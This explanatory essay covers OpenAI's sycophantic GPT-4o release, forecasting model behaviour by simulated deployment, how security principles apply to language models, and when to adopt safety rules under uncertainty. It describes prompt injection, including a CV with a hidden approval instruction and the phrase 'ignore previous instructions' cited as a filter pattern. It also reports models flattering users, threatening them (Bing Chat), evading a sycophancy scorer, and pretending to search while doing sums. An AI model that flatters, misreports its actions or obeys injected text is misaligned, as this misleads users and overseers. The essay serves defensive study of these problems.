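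The testers' record is harder to judge because GG, the late-March version that OpenAI went back to, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and the company kept GG because it did not want to lose gains in maths, science and coding. Either the testers had objected to GG as well and OpenAI overruled them twice, or they had missed a similar fault a month earlier, and neither account shows which.

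The harm from the decision is also uncertain. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. But HH was available for only a few days, so these cases are better evidence of the harm from months of sycophantic models than from this launch.

### Records that would settle it

OpenAI could find out how far to trust its testers by keeping the following for every update, including those that nobody objected to:

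- each tester's verdict, with example conversations, written before the A/B results arrive
- the number of testers who tried the update and had no objection
- the launch decision and the reason for it
- a later judgment of whether the update was seriously flawed, by people who do not know what the testers said and who use a definition fixed in advance

This would be slow, because OpenAI released only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If testers objected to 3 of 20 sound updates, the best estimate of their false-alarm rate would be 15%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3% to 38%. The company could learn faster by asking testers to judge the many candidate versions it builds for each update. It could also include HH among them, unlabelled, to see which testers notice it.

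If a company blocks every update its testers dislike, it never learns which objections were mistaken. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a partial solution. OpenAI takes recent conversations from users who allow this, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another. Automatic graders then count unwanted behaviour in the new replies before any user has used the new model. The method cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages, but HH's flattery was far more common than that.

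OpenAI has also checked these forecasts against outcomes, much as it could check its testers' judgments. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it fixed its predictions for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour before looking at how often they occurred in real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) reports the results for this and earlier releases. Where the frequency of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 comparable cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, did so in 7 of 13.

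The scoring also showed failures. Across all 20 behaviours, the simulation did no better overall than assuming nothing would change from the previous model. It also predicted that GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking", using a web browser to do sums while pretending to search, 1.7 times per 100,000 replies. The actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Nobody has comparable figures for vibe checks, so we can't tell whether they do better or worse.

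Such records are useful only if the method stays the same long enough for someone to check it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, reports that the company could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let qualitative concerns block a launch. Three months later, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) concluded that outsiders could not tell whether the corrective measures were real, because OpenAI had published only high-level summaries and had not arranged independent verification.

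Better evidence on the tests came a week later. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gave sycophancy scores, where lower is better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the standard GPT-5 model 0.052 and the version that reasons before answering 0.040. In early A/B tests with real users, the standard model gave sycophantic replies 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users. When OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer shortly afterwards, it announced that internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy", according to *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on its developer forum. OpenAI had evidently begun to test even small changes of personality for sycophancy.

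But OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training, which risks repeating the mistake it made with users' ratings. A model can learn to avoid only the flattery that the scorer detects. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz raised this worry in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, arguing that sycophancy is more dangerous when users do not notice it, though he agreed that making it subtler was a large improvement in the short term. Testers who talk freely with a model are one of the few checks on this, because they may notice flattery that the scorer misses.

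Later reports include less information about sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), which covers a fast chat model released in March, has no score for it, and neither do the safety results in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) from May. OpenAI may still run the test internally. It now publishes results on a related danger, emotional reliance on the chatbot, from simulated conversations with many messages.

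Some faults in how a model talks still reach users. TechRound's *ChatGPT Has Been Flattering You And It Could Be Costing Your Business* reports that in March 2026 OpenAI released an update to reduce "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…". Testers had disliked a similar trait in HH, its eagerness to keep the conversation going. The company also had a commercial reason to tolerate such phrasing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition, with a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

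OpenAI faced another conflict between warning signs and good results from users when it launched GPT-5.3 Instant. In offline self-harm tests, 88.4% of the model's replies were acceptable, compared with 93.6% for its predecessor, according to figures OpenAI gave in May. The company found no increase in undesirable self-harm replies in online experiments and released the model, saying it would investigate why the two results differed. When it released GPT-5.5 Instant two months later, it was still promising to investigate such differences.

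This decision was easier to defend than the one about HH. In the online experiments, OpenAI had checked for the harm itself as well as whether users were happy. Offline tests with difficult prompts also predict real use poorly, if their record for OpenAI's reasoning models (7 correct predictions out of 13) is typical. But OpenAI did not say how many conversations it had reviewed, so it could have missed a sizeable increase in the harm.

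OpenAI has widened the range of problems that can stop a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the company had introduced alignment evaluations that a model must pass before most employees can use it as a coding agent. These are still measurements, whereas the promise of May 2025 was about concerns that nobody could yet measure. There seems to be no public case of OpenAI holding back a launch because its testers felt uneasy. It may have done so quietly, the testers may have had no serious objections since, or the company may have overruled them again. Georgetown Law asked in 2025 for the testers' internal reports and for what OpenAI did in response to each one. Those documents would show which of these happened.

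## Checking whether a security rule carries over to AI systems

Testers from computer security bring general rules as well as findings. A tester may advise the company to give the email assistant as little access as possible, or to fix the whole class of flaw instead of blocking one scammer's message. These rules come from ordinary software, where each works for a particular reason. Before making a rule binding, a company can check whether that reason still holds for a system that contains a language model.

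### Where the rules come from

Several of the best-known security rules began as one engineer's experience. According to Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* (2012), Jerome Saltzer listed five design principles in 1974 that he had seen at work in Multics, an early multi-user computer system. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight. They explained that nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, so designers had to rely on principles learned from experience. They supported the principles with reasons rather than measurements. They wrote that the principles "serve best as warnings" and that a designer who breaks one should check whether it causes trouble.

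The 1975 list of eight principles includes least privilege, safe defaults and open design. It does not include fixing classes of flaws or layered defence ("defence in depth"). Layered defence came later, and *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) calls it the most prominent addition.

Fifty years later, much of what researchers believe about security practice still rests on informal evidence. For *An Exploratory Study on the Engineering of Security Features* (2025), Hermann, Peldszus and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners because assumptions about how developers choose and build security features rested largely on "common sense or individual examples". A company therefore can't assume that a well-known rule has strong evidence behind it, even for ordinary software.

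### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving every program and user only the access they need for the job. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to inspect when someone suspects misuse.

Restricting permissions works whatever the cause of the misbehaviour, so it applies to language models too. If an email assistant has no means of sending mail, hidden text can't make it send any. Testers can confirm this by removing the permission and checking that the action is now impossible. The restriction has to be in ordinary software outside the model, which behaves the same way every time, because telling the model not to send mail only makes it less likely to do so.

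It is harder to decide how much access an AI agent needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with phone apps. An app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can choose the permissions in advance, and others can inspect the code to see whether it needs them. An agent gets its task from the user in everyday language. If the user wants a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service where programmers track their work, the agent only needs to open that page and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions. By then it has also read text from strangers, which could influence the choice of permissions. Clearing the agent's memory would remove this danger but make the agent less useful.

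Security rules are also hard to apply to agents that operate a web browser, because a rule about clicks and keystrokes cannot distinguish a harmless click from a harmful one. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system that applies its rules to the messages the browser sends to websites, because those messages show what each click would do.

A simpler rule, which doesn't require predicting what the task needs, is that while a model is processing material from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C takes this rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under it, an assistant reading a stranger's email could not open the user's files. The assistant would also be less convenient, since it could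 not add the stranger's suggested meeting to the user's calendar.

### Safe defaults

A system with safe defaults refuses access unless someone has specifically allowed it. Designers of a large system are bound to forget something, and Saltzer and Schroeder preferred safe defaults because of what happens when they do. If the designers forget to allow something legitimate, users are refused and soon complain, whereas a system that allows access by default lets through anything dangerous they forgot to forbid, and perhaps nobody notices.

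The same reasoning applies to an agent's actions, because a developer can list the permitted ones. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a rule that an agent may never email an address outside the user's contact list, enforced by software that stops the task if the agent tries.

However, a developer can't list every acceptable answer to every question. A general chatbot has to allow most answers and block the harmful ones, so its blocks fail in the way Saltzer and Schroeder warned about. David C advises against relying on filters for known bad phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can reword the message endlessly. A company can therefore require safe defaults for its assistant's actions much more readily than for its written answers.

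Research on safe defaults is of little help here. Ruohonen (2024), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), reviewed 148 papers and described the research as lacking much traditional empirical evidence. Only one paper was about AI, and Ruohonen suspected it of containing "tortured phrases", odd substitutes for standard terms that can be a sign of disguised copying. Ruohonen searched two publishers' libraries for "safe" or "secure" together with "default", so the review could have missed AI research that uses other words. For now, the argument about mistakes supports the rule better than any study of AI does.

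### Layered defences

The closest principle in the 1975 paper is separation of privilege. A lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because different people can hold the keys and no single accident, deception or breach of trust will open it.

Layered safeguards help only if they fail on different occasions. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) illustrates this with arithmetic. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.1¹⁰, or 1 in 10 billion. If they always fail together, the chance is 10%, which is worse than using a single safeguard that fails 1% of the time. If just one case in 100 defeats all ten at once, the chance is at least 1%, about 100 million times the figure for independent failures.

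Ordinary software often lacks this independence. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment in which Knight and Leveson compared programs that people had written separately to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a problem. Nogueira and colleagues found the same pattern in programs that twelve AI models wrote for 224 problems. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. They studied programs, not safeguards, but a company that uses one language model to check another should expect the two to share some mistakes too.

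Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses in seven AI safety methods and tentatively concluded, by reasoning rather than experiment, that many of them could fail for the same reasons. *AgentKernel* (2026) explains that if a security check is part of the text the model works from, one successful prompt injection can defeat both the check and the action it was guarding. Several injection filters in a row also act more like one layer of defense than several. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that extra layers can even do harm, because one mechanism may accidentally weaken another.

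Testers can measure how often the email assistant and a filter fail on the same attacks by running the filter on attacks that have already fooled the assistant. Suppose the assistant ignores 90% of hidden instructions, and the filter catches 90% of them when tested alone. If the two fail independently, 1% of attacks will succeed. If the filter catches only half of the attacks that fool the assistant, 5% will. A plain list of approved websites is less likely to fail on the same attacks as the assistant, because hidden text cannot change which sites are on the list.

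### No reliance on secrecy

Saltzer and Schroeder argued that security should depend on keeping keys or passwords secret rather than the design, because keys and passwords are easier to protect. Many people can then review the design without weakening security, and the design of a widely distributed system will not stay secret anyway. Auguste Kerckhoffs had made a similar argument about military ciphers in 1883. Security practitioners now use "security by obscurity" as a criticism.

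Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, ask what AI developers can learn from this history, though they discuss openness about AI in general rather than how to protect AI from attack. They concede that hiding a design can help, because attackers first have to work out how the system functions. But they warn that relying on secrecy gives a company false confidence, and that secrecy also keeps out people who would have found flaws. Security researchers and practitioners reached this view over decades. Hall and colleagues write that a substantial part of it, which they do not quantify, "lies in folklore and institutional memory", with few written records.

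The main example is anonymisation. Organisations used to publish personal data, such as Netflix users' film-viewing histories, after trying to remove identifying details. Some experts had doubts, but organisations took the risk seriously only when researchers showed that they could identify people in the published data. Researchers then developed differential privacy, a mathematical framework for limiting what published results reveal about any one person, and organisations became more careful. Open criticism clearly helped here, but we can't tell how often it helps from one field chosen as an illustration.

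Hall and colleagues draw three lessons for AI:

- Developers should state precisely which failures their safeguards do not cover.
- They should welcome outside testing and agree on how researchers report flaws. At present the terms of service of many AI products prohibit or discourage such research.
- Where people cannot avoid a technology, they need arrangements such as certification or regulation that let them trust it without understanding it.

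Hall and colleagues also describe differences that make openness harder for AI systems. A model's behaviour depends on its training data, which may be private, while ordinary software is mostly separate from the data it handles. AI developers also train and judge systems with numerical measures, and people may game a measure once they know it. They know of no good parallel in security research for a system that becomes less useful simply because its full details are public.

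A cipher can be public because its safety depends on a small secret key that the owner can replace if it leaks, but a language model's safeguards have no such key. Flaws in a model can also be hard to repair after someone publishes them. For this reason, Sam Marks, whom Hall and colleagues cite, asked whether AI has more in common with biosecurity than with computer security.

The company should therefore assume that attackers will learn how its safeguards work, and give its testers the same knowledge. The case for publishing every detail of those safeguards is weaker.

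### Fixing the class of flaw

Security practitioners often complain about organisations that block one attack at a time. *Security Mindset*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a practitioner with more than 20 years' experience, describes a client whose website was vulnerable to cross-site scripting every year. In this kind of attack, an attacker gets a website to run code in other visitors' browsers. After each test, the client wrote a more complicated filter to block the latest attack, and the next year the tester got past it. The proper fix was to encode the text so that browsers would display it instead of running it.

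That fix works because it makes the whole class of mistake impossible, so it blocks even attacks of that kind that nobody has thought of. The practitioner eventually found such fixes for about 80% of web vulnerabilities, by their own estimate, which suggests that class-wide fixes are common in ordinary software.

The best-known example is SQL injection. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Suppose a website looks up customers by inserting the name a visitor types into an SQL command. An attacker can type a name, then punctuation that ends the website's command, then a command of their own, such as one to list every customer. The database receives all of this as a single piece of text and carries out both commands.

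Developers can prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query. The website sends the database a command with a gap in it, and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the gap. The database then treats that text as data, even if it looks like a command. According to David C, SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare, after a decade of break-ins led to better defaults.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, but a prompt has no equivalent of the gap. In David C's example, a recruiter asks a language model to judge job applicants' CVs, and one applicant has hidden a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve them. The model receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts what should come next. Developers can label the CV as data or train the model to give the recruiter's words priority, but nothing in the model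 guarantees that it will treat the two differently. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete cure like the one for SQL injection.

He had noticed that many colleagues with web security experience wrongly assumed that a lesson that was true of databases also applied to language models. A company that follows their advice might buy a product marketed as stopping prompt injection and then give its assistant access it should not have.

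The 2026 survey of threats to AI agents reports that StruQ, a method that puts instructions and data into separate input channels, substantially reduced successful injections in controlled tests. This makes StruQ useful, though it doesn't give the guarantee that a parameterised query does.

A perfect separation might not even be desirable. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that agents are useful partly because they act on instructions they come across. An agent has to follow a tool's documentation to use the tool. If it is summarising a GitLab issue and finds that the issue depends on another, the user may well want it to read both. Web browsers face a similar problem when pages load code from elsewhere, but they know where the code came from and can confine it. Agents usually lack reliable versions of these protections.

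David C recommends treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone without its special privileges can trick into using them on their behalf. Designers can fix this flaw in ordinary software, but David C argues that with a language model they can only make the trick harder and limit what it achieves. If the remaining risk is too great, they should perhaps not use a language model for the job.

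The company can still eliminate some classes of harm by changing the software around the model. Systems such as CaMeL and FIDES have the agent write its plan as program code, which security tools can analyse before it runs. For the email assistant, the company can require the separate check on links, because ordinary software can enforce it, but can't honestly require that the model never obey hidden text. Such design rules need careful wording, but they don't depend on fixing the model.

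### The dispute over the security mindset

Some people think AI developers should adopt a whole way of thinking from security. Schneier (2008) illustrates it in *The Security Mindset* with a toy ant farm whose maker posts live ants to the buyer. A security professional notices that the company will post ants to any address a customer gives.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied the idea to AI in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue. A programmer with "ordinary paranoia" imagines attacks and blocks them, for example by encrypting the password file and hiding the key. A programmer with security mindset, the deeper skill, removes the need to assume that the file or the key will stay secret. The system instead stores a scrambled version of each password, which it can check against what a user types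 but cannot turn back into the password.

Yudkowsky thinks this matters for AI because any powerful search can be dangerous, with or without an enemy. A program that accepts a kilobyte of input has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them cause trouble, random use will never hit one, but something that searches for them might. A highly capable AI system looking for ways to achieve a goal could carry out such a search. He therefore wants designs that stay safe however capable the system becomes. For instance, a system could stop and wait for approval whenever its abilities had grown by more than a set amount, so that safety would not depend on a person pressing a button in time. A sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, treats the mindset as most important for new kinds of systems, which have no established practice to follow.

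The LessWrong practitioner supports this from experience. In software, a system that nobody has designed to resist a certain failure will have that failure, and the practitioner expects the same of advanced AI. People also needed many examples of cross-site scripting before they understood the proper fix, while the first catastrophic AI failure might be the last. These are reasonable grounds for planning ahead, but the post also predicts total annihilation by default. The practitioner admits having only intuition for that prediction, and twenty years of feedback from web security did not test it.

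Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, rejects the analogy, arguing that machine learning has little in common with security. A model often still works after developers swap neighbouring layers or double its size, while similar changes to a cipher would usually ruin it. His main objection is that the training process is not an opponent. A defence that blocks 99% of new attacks soon blocks almost none because attackers adapt, but a training method that gives a model good values 99% of the time does not get worse with use. Pope accepts that users attack finished models and that an AI system with bad goals would be an opponent, but he thinks developers should concentrate on not creating such a system.

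He adds that security people can usually tell when they have broken something, whereas AI researchers disagree about what a given failure means. A related complaint, from the forum comment *I believe the security mindset is inappropriate for AI*, is that real security practice counts a failure only when someone demonstrates it, and few of the proposed catastrophic failures have met that standard.

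*Where Does Adversarial Pressure Come From?* argues that this pressure can arise without hostile intent. A safety measure rests on assumptions, and it fails if one of them is false. Developers build AI systems to discover what is true, so a more capable system is more likely to run into the false assumption. For example, developers might remove dangerous information from the training data and assume that the model cannot know it, but a capable enough model might work it out from what remains. *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* likewise argues that AI systems call for a security mindset because they learn, whether or not they work against anyone.

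OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o gives this reply some support. Nobody attacked the model; it learned to flatter because OpenAI rewarded it partly for users' approval, which flattery earned. Pope could answer that this was an ordinary training mistake, which OpenAI noticed within days and reduced in later models. The two sides disagree most about whether training will produce systems that actively work against their developers, and none of these arguments includes a measurement that would settle it.

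### Misuse and accidents

A company can apply security rules without resolving that dispute if it asks whether the cause of a failure will adapt to the safeguard. Suppose a filter stops 99% of the messages that would mislead the email assistant. If 10,000 harmless messages would confuse it by accident, about 100 will still get through, and the filter has prevented nearly all the trouble. Now suppose a scammer who needs only one success tries 100 different messages, each with an independent 1% chance of getting through. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

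The rules differ in how much this matters:

| Rule | Against accidents | Against deliberate misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Limits the damage | Limits the damage even if the attacker controls the model's output |
| Safe defaults | Block actions that nobody considered | Block them too, unless the attacker can misuse a permitted action |
| Layered defences | Help unless the layers share a weakness | Help less, because an attacker can search for a message that beats every layer |
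| No reliance on secrecy | Matters mainly because outside reviewers find mistakes | Matters more, because attackers can learn the design |
| Fixing the class of flaw | A partial fix removes most of the harm | An attacker can find whatever a partial fix leaves open |

Least privilege and safe defaults for actions are the easiest rules to justify for AI, because ordinary software can enforce them and they help in both situations. A rule that relies on layers of defense or on a partial fix needs evidence from testers who know about the safeguard and keep changing their attacks.

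Training can make an accidental fault behave more like an attack, since a model trained against a test for flattery may keep whatever flattery the test misses. As a precaution, the company can keep a separate test that it never uses in training.

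## Deciding whether to act now or wait for evidence

Suppose the company has tested the email finding as well as it can. Its testers can make the assistant show a scammer's link, and a separate check on links stops most of these attacks. Nobody knows whether scammers will use the method on customers, but a six-month study would settle it. The company has to decide whether to require the link check before the study is finished.

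### When a rule is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *L* the loss it would then cause if nobody acted, *r* the fraction of that loss the rule would prevent, and *C* the cost of the rule, which the company pays whether or not the danger is real. Without the rule, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, the expected loss falls to *p*(1 − *r*)*L*, but the company also pays *C*. The rule is therefore worth having when

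*pL* > *p*(1 − *r*)*L* + *C*, which simplifies to *p* > *C*/(*rL*).

In an invented example, the danger, if real, costs a company $100,000 a month. The check would prevent 70% of that loss, but it costs $5,000 a month in delays and wrongly blocked links. The company should therefore require the check if it thinks the chance that the danger is real is more than about 7%, which is $5,000 / (0.7 × $100,000). In the invented GPT-4o example, an objection from testers raised the chance of a serious flaw from 5% to 17%, which would be enough to cross this threshold.

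Evidence about the fix matters as much as evidence about the danger. If the check stopped only 10% of the losses, the threshold would be 50%.

The loss should also include only what the AI system adds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, advises policymakers to focus on this "marginal risk", the risk beyond what people already accept from older technology such as search engines. If scammers would have taken 60 of the 100 through ordinary email anyway, *L* is 40 and the threshold rises to 18%.

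### What a study is worth

Suppose the company puts the chance of a real danger at 20% and plans for the next 60 months. The table compares three options with never having the rule.

| Option | Value if *p* is 0.2 | Value if *p* is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Act now, and drop the rule if the study refutes the danger | 756 | 166.5 |
| Wait, and act after the study only if the danger is real | 702 | 175.5 |
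| Act now with a rule that nobody can ever remove | 540 | −90 |

If the danger is real, the rule prevents losses of 70 a month and costs 5, a net gain of 65. Acting now has a 20% chance of gaining 65 a month for 60 months, which is worth 780 on average, and an 80% chance of wasting 5 a month for six months, which costs 24 on average. Its expected value is therefore 756. Waiting has the same 20% chance of gaining 65 a month, but for only 54 months, so it is worth 702. The permanent rule prevents expected losses of 14 a month for 60 months (840) and costs 5 a month throughout (300), so it is worth 540.

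At a 20% chance, the rule gains 9 a month on average while the study is running, or 54 over the six months. At a 5% chance, it loses 1.5 a month on average, or 9 over the six months, so the company should wait. It should still do the study, because there is a 5% chance that it will need the rule for the remaining 54 months.

The value of information is how much a decision is expected to improve if someone answers a question before making it. Without the study, and with a 20% chance that the rule works, the company's best choice would be to keep the rule for all 60 months, which has an expected value of 540. The study raises the expected value to 756, so the company should be willing to pay up to 216 for it. That gain comes entirely from the 80% chance that the company can drop a useless rule after six months.

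The study would be worth the most, about 251, if *p* were at the 7% threshold. At a higher *p* the company is already fairly sure it wants the rule, and at a lower *p* it is fairly sure it doesn't. If several dangers have similar stakes, the company should study the ones whose *p* is closest to the threshold before the ones its testers find most convincing.

These figures assume that the study is never wrong. Suppose it reports a danger one time in ten when there is none, and misses a real danger three times in ten. After a reassuring result, the chance of a real danger would still be 7.7%. That is above the threshold, so the study couldn't change the company's decision to keep the rule. If the study missed only two real dangers in ten, a reassuring result would lower the chance to 5.3%, and the company could drop the rule.

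### Rules and harms that cannot be undone

Economists have studied a similar problem in land development. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered land that nobody can restore after building on it. If people will later learn more about what the wild land is worth, they have an extra reason to preserve it for now, because they can still build later but cannot undo a building. Economists call this extra benefit quasi-option value, which the OECD defines in its guidance as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The OECD also notes that the costs of a policy can be irreversible.

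A permanent rule therefore needs much stronger evidence than one the company can drop. Over 60 months, the permanent rule is worth 4,200*p* − 300 and waiting for the study is worth 3,510*p*, so the permanent rule is better only if *p* is above about 43%. For a rule the company can drop, the threshold is only 7%.

Rules often outlast their reasons, so a company shouldn't count a rule as removable just because someone has the authority to remove it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on how firms adopt AI, makes the related point that a firm planning to decide later about an investment has a real option only if it has a credible right to change course, a limited downside and a meaningful decision left to make.

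Irreversible harm, by contrast, favours acting early. Suppose the danger, if real, also has a 6% chance of causing a single catastrophe during the six-month study, with a loss of 50,000. Suppose too that the rule would have a 70% chance of preventing it. At *p* = 0.2, having the rule during the study is then worth an extra 0.2 × 0.06 × 0.7 × 50,000, or 420. The removable rule rises from 756 to 1,176 and the permanent one from 540 to 960, while waiting stays at 702, so even the permanent rule is now better than waiting. At *p* = 0.05, the removable rule overtakes waiting, by 271.5 to 175.5, but the permanent rule is worth only 15.

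The formula works poorly for very large losses, however. A 1% monthly chance of losing 50,000 adds 500 to the expected monthly loss and lowers the threshold to 1.2%. If that loss were a hundred times as large, the threshold would be about 1 in 7,000, and almost any scenario a tester could describe would meet it. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities reliably, and no company can adopt every rule that would follow. Some of those rules could also contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by delaying an urgent security repair.

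In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind argue that developers must prepare for harms large enough to "significantly harm humanity" before the evidence is clear, because they can't wait for such harms to happen before deciding how to prevent them. Medical guideline panels similarly may give strong advice on weak evidence when a patient's life is in danger. Shah and colleagues give priority to risks where they can foresee how an AI system might acquire the necessary abilities, and leave more speculative ones, such as novel risks from superintelligence, to later research.

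A developer can safely prepare for the next few steps in AI progress and postpone the rest only if abilities grow fairly smoothly as developers add computing power and research effort. Growth that is smooth in this sense can still be very fast, and AI systems that automate research might leave people little time to react. If abilities jump instead, a postponed danger could arrive before anyone has prepared for it.

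They also leave out lesser harms, though they agree that these matter. A scam through an email assistant counts as a lesser harm, so the company can use ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

### Working with a guessed probability

The 20% in the example is a guess, as it usually would be in practice. Nobody can confidently apply a rule with a probability threshold without knowing whether the probability is above or below it. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) raises this objection to precautionary rules for AI systems that might be able to suffer.

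The objection is less damaging when the company can drop the rule. Acting during the study gains 420*p* − 30, which comes to:

| Chance that the danger is real | Gain from acting during the study |
|---|---|
| 1% | −26 |
| 5% | −9 |
| 10% | 12 |
| 20% | 54 |
| 50% | 180 |

The better choice switches from waiting to acting when the probability of danger is somewhere between 5% and 10%, and a mistake in that range loses very little. The company can lose at most 30 by acting, if there is no danger, but up to 390 by waiting, if the danger is certain. If its testers' guesses range from 1% to 30%, the company can require the check without settling their disagreement, because on average acting loses 26 if the lowest guess is right and gains 96 if the highest is right.

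A mistake is more costly with a permanent rule, which would waste 300 if the danger turned out to be imaginary. If the check cost more to run, say 20 a month, the threshold would be 29%, and nearly all of the testers' guesses would favor waiting. So a company that can't estimate *p* well should focus on making the rule cheaper and easier to remove.

### When only use produces the evidence

In the worked example, the study gives the same answer whether or not the rule is in force. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher similarly assumed that information about the effects of development would arrive over time whether or not anyone built.

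Often the company can learn about a danger only by allowing the risky use. Suppose the proposed rule stopped the assistant from reading outside email at all, with the same costs and benefits as before. Scammers' messages would never reach the assistant, so the company would never learn whether they worked. At *p* = 0.2, acting now would be worth only 540, because the company would have no evidence for dropping the rule, while waiting would be worth 702. The company should therefore wait, even though the probability is well above the 7% threshold.

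*How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for society as a whole. When regulators learn about harms by watching real use, faster adoption is generally better, especially if people can reverse it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) also assumes that society learns about the risks over time, but finds that adoption should be gradual. Both results come from economic models, so they depend on the models' assumptions about learning and harm.

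A limited trial is often better than either adopting the rule for everyone or waiting for evidence. Suppose the company let 10% of its customers use the assistant without the rule for six months, and that this was enough to settle the question. It would give up a tenth of the 54 that the rule gains during the study, so the total would be about 751, almost as much as the original 756. The company would need those customers' consent, and the trial would be indefensible if a single failure might be catastrophic.

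Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose a similar approach for regulators in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. A regulator would first decide whether to release a system immediately or test it in a restricted setting, or "sandbox". After a test, the regulator would either release the system to the public or withdraw it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* also recommends that firms run pilots, because waiting keeps their options open but doesn't build ability inside the firm.

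### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Governments have also argued about whether to act now or wait for evidence. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the most capable AI models, and wrote that the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". That year seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University, argued in a statement on Stanford RegLab's website that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence for the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They warned that major laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good.

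*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that demanding evidence first can prevent anyone from collecting it. One reason is that AI companies are secretive. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on the causes. Companies also have a legal reason not to write dangers down. The paper quotes a legal advice website which warns that an engineer's email about a design flaw may later count against the company in court.

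The evidence that does appear is also uneven, they argue, because researchers study what is easy to measure. Openly prejudiced statements in a model's answers are fairly easy to find, but subtle bias in its choice of words is much harder to detect. A good record can also mislead people about the risk of a disaster. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986.

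Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation limits how they go about it, for example by making them register large models, report incidents or pay for outside risk assessments. They accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, though not a decisive one. But they consider it a reason not to postpone process regulation, which is mainly meant to improve understanding and usually costs much less. They list 15 process measures. Critics might object that these would lead to stricter rules later, but Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers.

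They also accuse five of the seventeen researchers of not disclosing ties to for-profit companies, including a vice-presidency at Meta and roles in founding several start-ups. A note was later added to the statement acknowledging that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but not which ones. The unlisted affiliations are a good reason to read the statement carefully, but they don't show that its argument is wrong. When Bommasani and others restated their position in *Science* in July 2025, they listed their industry ties.

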